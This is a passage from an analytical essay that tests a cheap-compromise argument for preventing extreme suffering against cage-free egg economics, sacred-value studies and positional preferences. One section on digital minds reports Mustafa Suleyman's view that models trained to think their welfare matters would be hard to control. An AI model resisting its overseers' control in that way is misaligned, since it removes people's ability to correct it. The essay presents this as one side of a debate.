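Laying hens are a good test of premise 3 because the cost of treating them better is fairly well known. The United States had 312 million hens laying eggs for eating on 1 July 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). A separate monthly count by USDA (2026) found 148.8 million cage-free hens, which leaves about 163 million in cages. The European Union had another 135.2 million caged hens in 2025, 34.5 percent of its flock, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

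Cages became popular because they save money. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) traces them to a 1931 trial in which Milton Arndt, a Pennsylvania metalworker, kept 220 birds outdoors and 220 in cages. The caged birds couldn't burn energy by moving around, so they ate less and laid more. In a modern battery cage, a hen can't flap her wings. Her suffering may not be extreme by the definitions given earlier, and cage-free hens can suffer badly too. If people care more about worse suffering, the record on cages will understate what they would pay to prevent extreme suffering.

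Bollard and Buckland put the extra cost of cage-free production at 19 cents a dozen, or about 1.6 cents an egg. They work for Open Philanthropy, which funds cage-free campaigns, but less committed sources give broadly similar figures. Ibarburu's *U.S. conventional egg cost of production and prices* (2026) puts the cost of producing a dozen caged eggs at about 79 cents in April 2026, so 19 cents is an increase of roughly a quarter. Videnova's *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn* (2026) reports that cage-free costs are at least 20 percent higher. FMI's *Executive Summary of Challenges Associated with the Transition to Cage Free Eggs*, an industry study, gives a minimum increase of 8 to 19 percent, depending on the type of expense.

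Ibarburu assumes that a hen lays 412 eggs in her working life. At 19 cents a dozen, keeping her out of a cage throughout would cost about $6.50. Doing the same for every caged hen in the United States would cost roughly $780 million a year, or a little over $2 per American.

The European estimate is lower still. According to a leaked draft law described by FarmingUK, the European Commission expects production costs to rise by about 0.3 euro cents per egg and shop prices by 0.53 percent. A third of that cost would come from also ending the routine killing of male chicks. The estimate is provisional. The change would also be smaller than in the United States, because European hens already live in larger "enriched" cages.

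By these figures, premise 1 is true of cages, because society would lose very little by giving them up, though an individual farmer might lose a lot. In April 2026, after the American flock had recovered from bird flu, a dozen eggs cost 79 cents to produce but were worth only about 22 cents to the farmer. Farmers in that position are unlikely to add another 19 cents to their costs voluntarily.

### Voting for one egg and buying another

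In 2018, Californians voted on Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the results with sales records from 877 stores. About 62 percent of voters supported the ban, but only 15 percent of the eggs Californians bought that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen.

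Vukina and colleagues explain this gap with a simple model. Let λ be what a person would pay to stop one dozen eggs from coming from caged hens, whoever buys them. Let p₁ be the price of caged eggs, p₂ the price of cage-free eggs and N₁ the number of other people buying a dozen caged eggs. A shopper's choice affects only one dozen, so she buys cage-free if

λ > p₂ − p₁.

A ban affects everyone's eggs. She would still pay only the extra cost of her own dozen, so she votes for it if

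λ > (p₂ − p₁) / (1 + N₁).

If cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more, she buys them only if λ is more than $1.37. But if a million other people buy caged eggs, she supports a ban as long as λ is more than about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Someone whose λ is 10 cents would buy caged eggs every week and vote to ban them, without being inconsistent.

In the model, the hens' welfare is a public good, meaning that everyone who values it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Taken literally, the model also implies that almost everyone who cares about hens at all would vote for the ban, so the 38 percent who voted against it would have to be indifferent to hens. But some of them may have disliked regulation.

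Across 18,837 voting precincts, the gap was wider where the price difference was larger, as the model predicts. But almost any theory predicts that higher prices deter shoppers, so this is weak evidence for the public-good explanation. The model also predicts a wider gap where there are more buyers, which a single statewide vote couldn't test.

In a laboratory experiment, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019, *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*) let people choose a snack and then vote on whether to ban the snacks made with caged eggs. About 80 percent of those who had chosen such a snack voted to ban it. The results gave some support to another explanation, that people lack information when they shop, and little to the public-good account. However, banning a few snacks spares very few hens, so participants may have had little public-good reason to vote for the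 ban.

Poor information would also explain some of what people buy. Bollard and Buckland describe a carton of caged eggs whose label advertised local hens on a vegetarian diet without added hormones. Shoppers who take the label to mean that the hens live well may believe they are already buying what they voted for.

People seem to value a ban on cages for hens more once they have one. Sakeni (2025), in *Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare by Removing the Ban*, asked residents of three states with bans how much cheaper eggs would have to be before they would support lifting them. The average answers were $1.12 a dozen in California, $1.07 in Massachusetts and $1.27 in Nevada, at least five times what cages save farmers. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which 32.5 percent of 3,000 respondents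 would not lift the ban for any saving. People may be less firm when they buy eggs than when they answer a survey.

Oddly, vegetarians in the survey asked for less money than other people. Faunalytics suggests this is because they eat more eggs in place of meat, so cheaper eggs matter more to them. Even the people most likely to represent the hens have interests that conflict with the hens' own.

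### Pledges and laws

Over the past decade, more than 2,700 companies have promised to stop using caged eggs, and by mid-2025 more than 1,400 had done so, according to Bollard and Buckland. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had kept 92 percent of the pledges with deadlines in 2024 or earlier. That figure counts companies, not hens, and many of the largest companies had until 2025. Walmart, Kroger and Target all backed away from their pledges before the deadline. When The Humane League (2026), a campaign group, checked on American food manufacturers after the deadline, most had followed through, but some had dropped their policies or stopped reporting.

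Ten American states have laws against battery cages or the sale of caged eggs, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. When egg prices rose in 2025, Nevada delayed its ban by 120 days and Arizona by seven years. The US Secretary of Agriculture, Brooke Rollins, pressed Congress to overturn all the state bans on selling caged eggs.

The EU banned barren battery cages from 2012 but still allows enriched ones. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports that nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, and that in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. The Commission missed the deadline, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not giving a new timetable.

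The Commission was due to present its proposal for hens on 9 December 2026. The leaked draft gives existing farms twelve years to convert, so some hens could still be in cages in 2040. Britain plans to phase out its remaining cages by January 2032, but that plan isn't final either.

Despite the delays, the share of hens that are cage-free has grown. Between around 2015 and mid-2025, it rose from about 13 to 45 percent in the United States, from 44 to 62 percent in Europe and from 50 to 82 percent in Britain. By August 2026 the American share was almost 48 percent.

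### Expense, indifference or poor coordination

Hundreds of millions of hens are still in cages. This could be because better housing is expensive, few people care, or the people who care can't act together. The American figures help distinguish between these explanations.

| | Dollars per dozen |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of producing cage-free eggs, 2025 | 0.19 |
| Extra price in California stores, 2018 | 1.37 |
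| Extra price at a Target store in Chicago, 2025 | 1.70 |
| Saving that residents want before lifting a ban | 1.07–1.27 |

The premium that the Chicago shopper had to pay for cage-free eggs was about nine times the extra cost of producing them. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99 a dozen, the same price as its caged eggs in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland think that supermarkets add a large markup to cage-free eggs where they can sell both kinds, because some customers will pay it. A ban makes cage-free eggs the basic product, so stores have to price them for everyone. A USDA analysis of prices from 2008 to 2018 also found that state laws on hen housing lowered the cage-free premium by about 7 percentage points.

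Shopping therefore understates how much people care, because a shopper who would pay 19 cents never gets the chance. But many people do seem to care only a little. Videnova reports that by September 2026 American farms were producing more cage-free eggs than they could sell as cage-free, and some were packing them as ordinary eggs. Too few customers were willing to pay for the better housing.

Poor coordination is probably the largest part of the explanation. Most voters will accept a small cost if everybody has to bear it, but few will bear it alone. Even with voters' support, officials have to write the law, enforce it and resist pressure to delay it, and egg producers follow these decisions much more closely than people who care slightly about hens. This may be why a promise backed by nearly 1.4 million signatures could slip by three years.

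Advocates for hens made most of their progress by putting public pressure on companies and working for new laws, rather than by paying for the change. This changed what companies could expect if they refused. Bollard and Buckland estimate that fewer than a thousand full-time campaigners have spared over 300 million hens from cages. Covering the extra cost of $6.50 per hen would have taken nearly $2 billion.

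In an earlier attempt at compromise, around 2012, the Humane Society of the United States, which had given up hope of a cage-free industry, backed a law that would have moved hens into larger enriched cages. The pork industry kept no hens, but it blocked the law because it feared any law on farm animal welfare. The hens did better in the end because campaigners went on to demand cage-free housing.

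### Minds that might not suffer

Nearly everyone accepts that hens can suffer, but it is much less clear whether an AI system could, and a proxy who isn't sure will pay less to protect it. Someone who would give $100 to protect a mind that certainly suffers might give only $25 if she thought there was a one in four chance that it did. If protection costs $40, she won't pay for it, and the mind will go unprotected even if it does suffer.

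*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent. For 2100, the figures were 70 and 60 percent. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far weaker than for protecting animals. AI has changed a great deal since 2024, so these opinions may have changed too.

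AI systems also differ from hens in that they can talk. A digital mind could in principle ask for better treatment, or bargain for it if it owned anything. But as Forethought points out, people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. Such a mind's statements about its own condition would be poor evidence of whether anyone was wronging it. A developer who found complaints inconvenient could also remove them without fixing their cause.

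Some laws already deny legal standing to animals and AI systems. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to both, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Neither law prevents a state from protecting AI systems in other ways, just as American states punish cruelty to animals without treating them as persons. But a being without standing depends on someone else to bring its case.

On 8 October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), it covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, research and dark themes in fiction. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

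Such a narrow rule probably costs the company little, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would give up to protect digital minds. It also mainly covers how people treat models in use. In Tomasik's example of suffering robots, the pain came from a profitable training method, and giving up that method would be a much harder test.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, money spent on their welfare is wasted. He has since also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, as reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026).

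The second objection is about what people would have to give up to prevent suffering, and it would matter even if Suleyman were wrong about consciousness. If kindness to AI systems made them dangerous, premise 1 would fail for digital minds, since almost everyone values staying in control of them. But the objection applies to what developers teach a model about itself. A developer that had reason to think a training method was painful could stop using it without telling the model anything about its welfare.

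### Whether a caring minority would pay

Forethought replies to such worries that a minority who care about digital minds could buy large improvements if these were cheap enough. How cheap they must be depends on the minority's wealth. If 2 percent of people care, earn 2 percent of all income and would spend a tenth of their income on digital welfare, they could afford measures that cost up to 0.2 percent of all income.

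Ending cages for hens easily passes this test. In the United States it would cost less than a hundredth of 1 percent of national income, so a minority of that size could have paid for it many times over. None has, even though many people say they care about hens.

One reason is that the people who care face the same problem as the shoppers, since each wants the hens out of their cages but would rather somebody else paid. Private payments would also have to continue every year, whereas a law can shift the cost to everyone who eats eggs. The closest thing to a purchase is a scheme, mentioned by Bollard and Buckland, in which companies that still use caged eggs in some places pay for extra cage-free eggs elsewhere.

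Forethought expects this to become easier with superintelligent AI, since vast numbers of AI delegates could look for deals for people at almost no cost. For example, they could collect pledges that nobody has to pay unless enough others pledge too. This would help with some of what went wrong for hens. A delegate could also tell a shopper what a vague label means, or find a supermarket that charges her 19 cents extra instead of $1.70.

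But even when negotiation is cheap, people can still leave others to pay. A donor saves money by staying out of a deal that is likely to go ahead without her, and a good delegate would realize this sooner than she would. A delegate also can't make her care more than she does. Digital minds may also be much easier to multiply than hens. If their number grew a thousandfold and the cost of protecting each one stayed the same, the total cost would grow a thousandfold too, and the minority's income might not keep up.

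California's vote on cage-free eggs suggests that a law passed early would do more for digital minds than a fund to pay for their welfare. Californians who rarely bought cage-free eggs voted to require them, and they now want more than a dollar a dozen to change their minds. A rule against painful training methods might also last if voters adopted it before many companies depended on those methods. Voters would have to support it while most of them were still unsure whether the training hurt anyone.

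## Sacred values and goods treated as indivisible

In the survey on American cage bans, almost a third of respondents would not lift the ban for any saving on eggs. Premise 4 of the cheap-compromise argument assumes in part that the parties have a price, and these people seem not to have one. They may hold a sacred value, meaning one they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Their refusal happens to protect hens, but if powerful people held sacred values that required extreme suffering, no payment would persuade them to end it.

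### Why people refuse an offer

Suppose a village holds a yearly rite in which priests kill a bull slowly. B offers the village 100 to stop, and the village says no. There are several possible reasons:

- The villagers have a very high price. They would stop for 1,000, which B can't afford but a richer donor could.
- They are bargaining. They would stop for 20, but they call the rite priceless because they expect B to raise her offer.
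- They have no price. They think that selling the rite would be wrong, whatever the sum.

A larger offer would help B tell these cases apart. Villagers who are bargaining will accept once they think she has reached her limit, and villagers with a very high price will accept 1,000. Villagers who have no price will refuse 1,000, and may be angrier than they were about 100.

What people say about their values is weaker evidence. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members must not weigh it against ordinary goods. But they add that this is only the community's declared policy, and members may choose differently in practice.

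### Outrage at taboo trades

A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, as when a citizen sells her vote. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when a surgeon can save only one of two children.

Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups what they thought of deals that were either routine, such as paying a cleaner, or taboo for most Americans, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale for the taboo deals and 2.7 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly objected to any of them, though the sample included only 12. What counts as sacred therefore depends on the group, and a buyer may not realise that her offer is offensive.

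In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Outrage in the taboo version averaged 5.4 when Robert kept the money, 3.4 when he saved Johnny after long thought, and 1.5 when he saved him at once. In the tragic version, people thought better of Robert if he had found the decision hard.

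Considering a taboo trade can therefore damage someone's reputation, even if they turn it down. A village elder who asks for a week to think about B's money may lose the other villagers' trust. B might do better to offer something the village also holds sacred, such as a clinic that would save children's lives. The elders could then present the decision as a tragic choice, though B's opponents could still call the clinic a bribe.

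### Offering money or recognition

These students had nothing at stake, but *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports similar experiments with people whose homes and holy places were in dispute: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises, but they counted as "moral absolutists" only if they ruled out a compromise however much their people would gain from it. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

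Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first asked their side for a painful concession. The second added a material benefit, usually money. In the third, the enemy instead gave up something sacred of its own. Each group took part in two such experiments, and the table shows one per group.

| Group | Concession by their own side | Added money | Symbolic concession by the enemy |
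|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the US for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year from the US and EU for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel for each family for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

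People who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a benefit, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The money offered to the settlers came from the United States, so distrust of an enemy's offer can't be the whole explanation.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger or disgust, and cut by three quarters the odds that a settler would strongly support violence. They also roughly halved the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack.

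The researchers designed these concessions to have no material value. The settlers' deal, for example, already specified that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians were only giving up a claim. Ginges and colleagues also found that symbolic concessions did not seem to make people more confident that a deal would work, which suggests that settlers did not think giving up the claim made peace more likely to last.

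Some leaders spoke in similar terms. In 2006, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Leaders have more reason than survey respondents to exaggerate what they can't give up, so Hamad's statement could have been a bargaining position.

These results show that some people who would refuse any amount of money still respond to other kinds of offer. They show that the absolutists were less angry about some deals, not that they would have accepted any of them. The data also predate 2007, and the wars since then may have changed what people on either side would tolerate.

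### Iran's nuclear programme

Even a recent political issue can become a sacred value. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked 75 Iranians about giving up their country's nuclear programme, which the Iranian government had been presenting as a continuation of its struggle to nationalise oil half a century earlier. Eight of them said that Iran shouldn't stop, no matter how great the benefits. These eight predicted more public anger at a deal if it included $40 billion from the European Union. The paper describes this as a conceptual replication of the Israeli and Palestinian study, but the result rests on only eight people.

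In a later, larger survey, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) asked 1,418 participants about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. Other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if it refused.

About 14 percent treated nuclear energy as sacred, and 13 percent nuclear weapons. For energy, both the money and the threat made these people less willing to approve the deal and more likely to predict public anger. For weapons, neither made any difference. So the fact that people treat something as sacred is not enough to predict that payment will backfire. The other participants responded the same way with or without the payment, unlike the more flexible Israelis and Palestinians.

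The effect on approval was only just statistically significant. The participants were also far from typical Iranians, since 83 percent of the energy group were men and three quarters had degrees. Several researchers worked on all three studies, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

The people who held these values tended to feel closer to the Iranian regime than other participants, so they may have had more influence than their numbers suggest. Even so, in 2015 the government accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It kept the ability to enrich uranium, so it could say it had not given up a right. A government may have more room to bargain over a value that supporters hold sacred than its speeches suggest.

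### The Temple Mount

Some goods are hard to bargain over because the parties can't share them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this problem "issue indivisibility." In his basic example, two sides are dividing $100. Each could instead pay $20 to fight for a 50 percent chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than a fight. But if they can't split the prize, one side has to get nothing, and that side would prefer to fight.

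Fearon doubts that many disputes are over goods that can't be divided. The side that gets the prize could pay the other side $40, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska, or give way on a different issue. The two sides could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. When leaders can't make such arrangements, Fearon thinks the usual reason is domestic politics rather than the nature of the disputed good.

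The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is a difficult case for this view. Jews revere it as the site of their ancient temples, and Muslims call it the Haram al-Sharif, home to the al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock. At the Camp David summit in July 2000, the Israeli negotiator Amnon Lipkin-Shahak said that the site was stalling the talks and that agreement on everything else looked feasible, according to *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2013). Bill Clinton, who hosted the summit, later wrote that the two sides differed little over how to run Jerusalem and disagreed only about sovereignty.

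Israel and the United States offered the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, a side payment for accepting overall Israeli sovereignty in Jerusalem. They offered more than he had expected on settlements, refugees and borders, but he refused. Dumper (2000), in *Jerusalem and the Illusion of Israeli Sovereignty*, argues that Israel's concessions on the city were illusory compared with the actual situation there, so Arafat may have refused because the offer was poor. *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims* (2005) points out that many territorial claims involve both material and intangible concerns. We can't tell from one failed summit which of them was decisive.

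People have also shared the site without settling who owns it. After Israel captured East Jerusalem in 1967, its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left the daily running of the Temple Mount to the Waqf, an Islamic authority backed by Jordan, and kept Israel in charge of security. Muslims could pray there, while Jews and others could only visit. No law set this out, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Temple Mount post-Oct. 7*, but Israeli police enforced it and courts upheld it. The arrangement divided the uses of the site rather than the land, and Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, counts it as a successful compromise that reduced conflict.

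### Would drawing lots work?

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further than Fearon and argues that indivisibility can never explain a war by itself. War is already a kind of lottery. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, A can expect p and B can expect 1 − p, so both do better. Powell concludes that the obstacle is that the loser of the draw might go to war anyway.

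The argument assumes that each side cares only about who gets the prize and what is destroyed in the process. A believer may also care about how the winner is decided. Losing a holy place in battle can be an honourable defeat, but staking it on a coin toss is a taboo trade-off because it treats the place as something one may gamble with. In Fearon's example, a fair draw is worth $50 to each side and fighting is worth $30. If a believer feels that agreeing to the draw is a betrayal as bad as losing more than $20, he will prefer to fight.

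Drawing lots is also a poor way to rule out extreme suffering. B and the village may both prefer a coin toss to a fight over the rite, but the bull would still have a 50 percent chance of a slow death. A side payment or a change to the rite could prevent the suffering for certain.

### How places become indivisible

If people can make a place indivisible, they may also be able to make it divisible again. But the political scientist Ron Hassner, who emphasises believers' own convictions, argues that a place's sanctity is permanent once they have recognised a divine presence there. He also argues that a disputed territory seems more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts.

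Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, puts more weight on how politicians justify their claims. To win support, they appeal to principles that persuade their own side, and may end up making claims that leave no room for the other side's. *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, her book, compares Jerusalem and Northern Ireland, and notes that the two conflicts had once looked equally hopeless but diverged sharply within about a decade. After 2000, violence spread from the Temple Mount, while confidence grew that Northern Ireland was on the way to permanent peace.

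The anthropologist Richard Sosis also thinks scholars have been too pessimistic. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, he distinguishes sacred land, such as a homeland, from sacred spaces, such as mosques and cemeteries. Believers usually have only an abstract idea of their sacred land, so its borders can move. Sacred spaces have clear boundaries and are generally indivisible. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but in 2005 Israel dismantled its settlements there. Because Gaza is land rather than a sacred space in Sosis's terms, this example is more encouraging for disputes over the West Bank than for disputes over the Temple Mount.

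### When a sacred value requires suffering

A sacred value blocks a deal to prevent suffering only if honouring the value requires the suffering. If the villagers think they owe their god a bull, they might accept sacrificing it under anaesthetic, but not if they think they owe the god the bull's agony. The fanatics discussed earlier, who regard extreme punishment as a sacred duty, also hold a value that requires suffering.

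Religious rules are often flexible enough for the first kind of solution. Sosis draws on Roy Rappaport, who argued that religions hold firmly to their most abstract beliefs but adapt more specific rules as circumstances change. For example, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, although the law treated their presence as a defilement of sacred land. The soldiers wore identity tags labelled "Protestant B". A rule about exactly how a bull must die is specific, so priests might reinterpret it without feeling that they had given up anything sacred.

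B can't buy this reinterpretation openly, because villagers would have good reason to think the priests had sold it. She might have more success by publicly recognising the village's right to its religion and apologising for past attempts to suppress it. The experiments suggest that adding money to such an offer could make it less effective.

A sacred value can also require suffering that nobody wants. Some deep ecologists may have a sacred rule that humans must never interfere with wild nature. Any way of relieving a wild animal's pain would break this rule, so a deal would be impossible even if premise 2 were true. Tomasik's lifelike robots would be worse, since they are the kind of interference these ecologists object to. They might make an exception for a disease that humans introduced, because curing it would restore what was there before.

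### A sacred ban on torture

Sacred values can also protect victims. Suppose a government would pay 200 for permission to torture a prisoner, and the officials who enforce the ban on torture would sell that permission for as little as 100. At any price between the two, both sides gain and the prisoner suffers. If the officials regard the ban as sacred, they won't sell, so the prisoner is safe even though he has nothing to offer them.

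Outrage at taboo trades adds to this protection. If voters react to a minister who considers torture as people reacted to Robert's long deliberation, she will lose support even if she decides against it, so she has good reason not to raise the question. This deterrent works only in a community that already regards torture as unthinkable. Elsewhere, the same minister might gain votes by proposing it.

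But someone who would not torture anyone for any sum may still spend nothing to stop the torture of prisoners in another country. Premise 3 requires someone who will pay for prevention, and a sacred ban can stop its supporters from selling permission to torture without making any of them willing to pay to prevent it.

Treating a value as sacred can also rule out deals that would reduce suffering. Suppose a regime tortures 1,000 prisoners a year and offers to cut this to 100 if foreign governments sign a treaty that permits the remaining cases. A government that thinks nobody may ever authorise torture will refuse, and 900 more prisoners a year will be tortured than under the treaty. Taboos on markets can do similar harm. An organ market might save patients who now die waiting, but about 90 percent of people in surveys that Econlib describes opposed markets for organs and adoption.

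Refusing the treaty might still be right. If other regimes took it as a sign that some torture was acceptable, and tortured more than 900 additional people a year as a result, the treaty would increase the total number of people tortured. A government that weighed the consequences would try to estimate how many more people would be tortured, while one that regarded the ban as sacred would refuse the treaty whatever the estimate.

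The treaty's supporters could present it as a tragic choice between 100 victims and 1,000, which might cause less outrage than offering the regime trade or aid. However, the regime could stop torturing all 1,000 prisoners at any time, whereas Robert's hospital had only one liver.

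## Preferences about relative standing

Someone willing to compromise for enough in return can still refuse a deal that benefits them because a rival would benefit more. Premise 4 of the cheap-compromise argument therefore also assumes that each party judges a deal by its own gains. This isn't true of people with positional preferences, who care how their own position compares with someone else's. For example, they may want to earn more than a brother-in-law.

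Positional preferences, like kindness, are interdependent preferences, meaning that they depend on what other people have or do. A positional preference needn't involve a wish for others to suffer. A runner who wants to win would be just as pleased to beat people who enjoyed the race. So Premise 2, that no powerful party values suffering itself, could be true even in a world full of rivals who can't make a deal.

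### How rivalry narrows a deal

Suppose that A could stop a cruel practice at a cost of c, that stopping it is worth b to B, and that b is greater than c. If B pays A an amount t, A gains t − c and B gains b − t. Now let each party subtract k times the other's gain from its own, where k can differ between them. A accepts if t − c > k_A(b − t), which means that

t > (c + k_A b) / (1 + k_A).

B accepts if b − t > k_B(t − c), which means that

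t < (b + k_B c) / (1 + k_B).

A's gain must be more than k_A times B's, and B's gain must be more than k_B times A's. So A's gain must be more than k_A × k_B times itself, which is possible only if k_A × k_B is less than 1.

With a cost of $1 to A and a value of $100 to B, as in the earlier example, the results are as follows.

| k for both parties | Least A would accept | Most B would pay |
|---|---|---|
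| 0 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.25 | $20.80 | $80.20 |
| 0.5 | $34 | $67 |
| 1 | $50.50 | $50.50 |
| 2 | $67 | $34 |

When k is 0, each party looks only at its own gain, and the bargaining range is widest. When k is 0.5, A turns down $30, although that is thirty times what stopping would cost him. When k is 1, the range shrinks to a single price, at which each party gains $49.50 and subtracts the other's $49.50, so neither is better off than without a deal. Someone with a k of 1 cares only about the gap between the two gains, so two such people are in a zero-sum game.

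The condition k_A × k_B < 1 doesn't depend on b or c. Even if stopping the practice cost A one cent and were worth a million dollars to B, they would have no reason to agree if each had a k of 1. Premise 1, that prevention takes little away from other values, is therefore not enough to secure agreement when rivalry is this strong.

A deal is always possible if one party doesn't care about the other's gains, because the product is then zero. But that party may have to pay a lot. If k is 0 for B and 9 for A, for example, B would have to pay A more than $90.10. In a single deal, A would behave just like a spiteful person who would pay $9 to make B $1 worse off, though A's motive may be different.

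### How much people care about standing

In 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of people at Harvard's school of public health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

Later surveys have found the same kind of preference, though not always as often. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, got mostly similar results in France. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 adults in Germany to choose between receiving 3,000 euros a month while others received 2,000 and receiving 4,000 while others received 6,000. About 33 percent chose the lower income. People who said they often compared themselves with others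 were more likely to choose it, which suggests that the question measures concern about standing.

These answers are less of a problem for bargaining than they may seem. By the formula above, someone prefers the 3,000 euros if

3,000 − 2,000k > 4,000 − 6,000k,

which is true whenever k is more than 0.25. For the Harvard question, k has to be more than about 0.29. Two people only slightly above these levels could still agree on a wide range of prices. However, someone with a k of 2 would have given the same answers, so the surveys can't show how many people are too competitive to make a deal. They also asked about imaginary incomes and the average member of society, and people may feel more strongly about a particular rival.

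Concern about standing also depends on what people are comparing. In the German survey, 25 percent made the positional choice for leisure and 16 percent for debt. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a 2005 paper in which Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the things people were least positional about. People were also less positional about bad things, such as unpleasant dental work, than about good things. These findings are mildly encouraging for deals to prevent pain, but B will often pay in money, and income was the item for which the German respondents most often made the positional choice.

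### Trade with other countries

Trade policy offers a test closer to bargaining. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked 2,350 Americans about policies that would create or destroy jobs in the United States and in a partner country. When the policy created American jobs, average support was almost the same whether the partner gained or lost jobs (2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale).

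That average combines opposing preferences. People who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that helped both countries. Those who scored high preferred the one that hurt the partner country, as did the half of the sample who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of the other's. In the formula, k was positive for some people and negative for others.

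A k of zero doesn't imply generosity, either. Only 22 percent of participants supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. Such people may judge a deal by their own side's gains, as premise 4 requires, but premise 3 requires them to give up much to help strangers, which they are unlikely to do.

Yeung and Quek (2022, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*) ran a similar experiment during the trade war between the United States and China. When both countries stood to gain, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the partner stood to lose, concern for the partner offset this preference, even if the partner was China. This result is more hopeful than what Mutz and Kim found among people who see trade as a contest, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. A partner that loses jobs instead of gaining them both falls further behind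 and suffers harm, and Yeung and Quek tried to separate these two effects.

The partner's identity can matter too. In an experiment by David Rousseau that Yeung and Quek review, Americans considered an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to support it if that country was Canada or Russia than if it was China or Japan. The experiment dates from around 2002, and Americans may now answer differently about Russia.

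### The debate about relative gains between states

Political scientists have argued about the same problem between states. Realists hold that states have to protect themselves because no world government will do it for them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco argued that a state may therefore refuse a deal that would bring it large gains if its partner would gain more, since the partner could later use that advantage against it.

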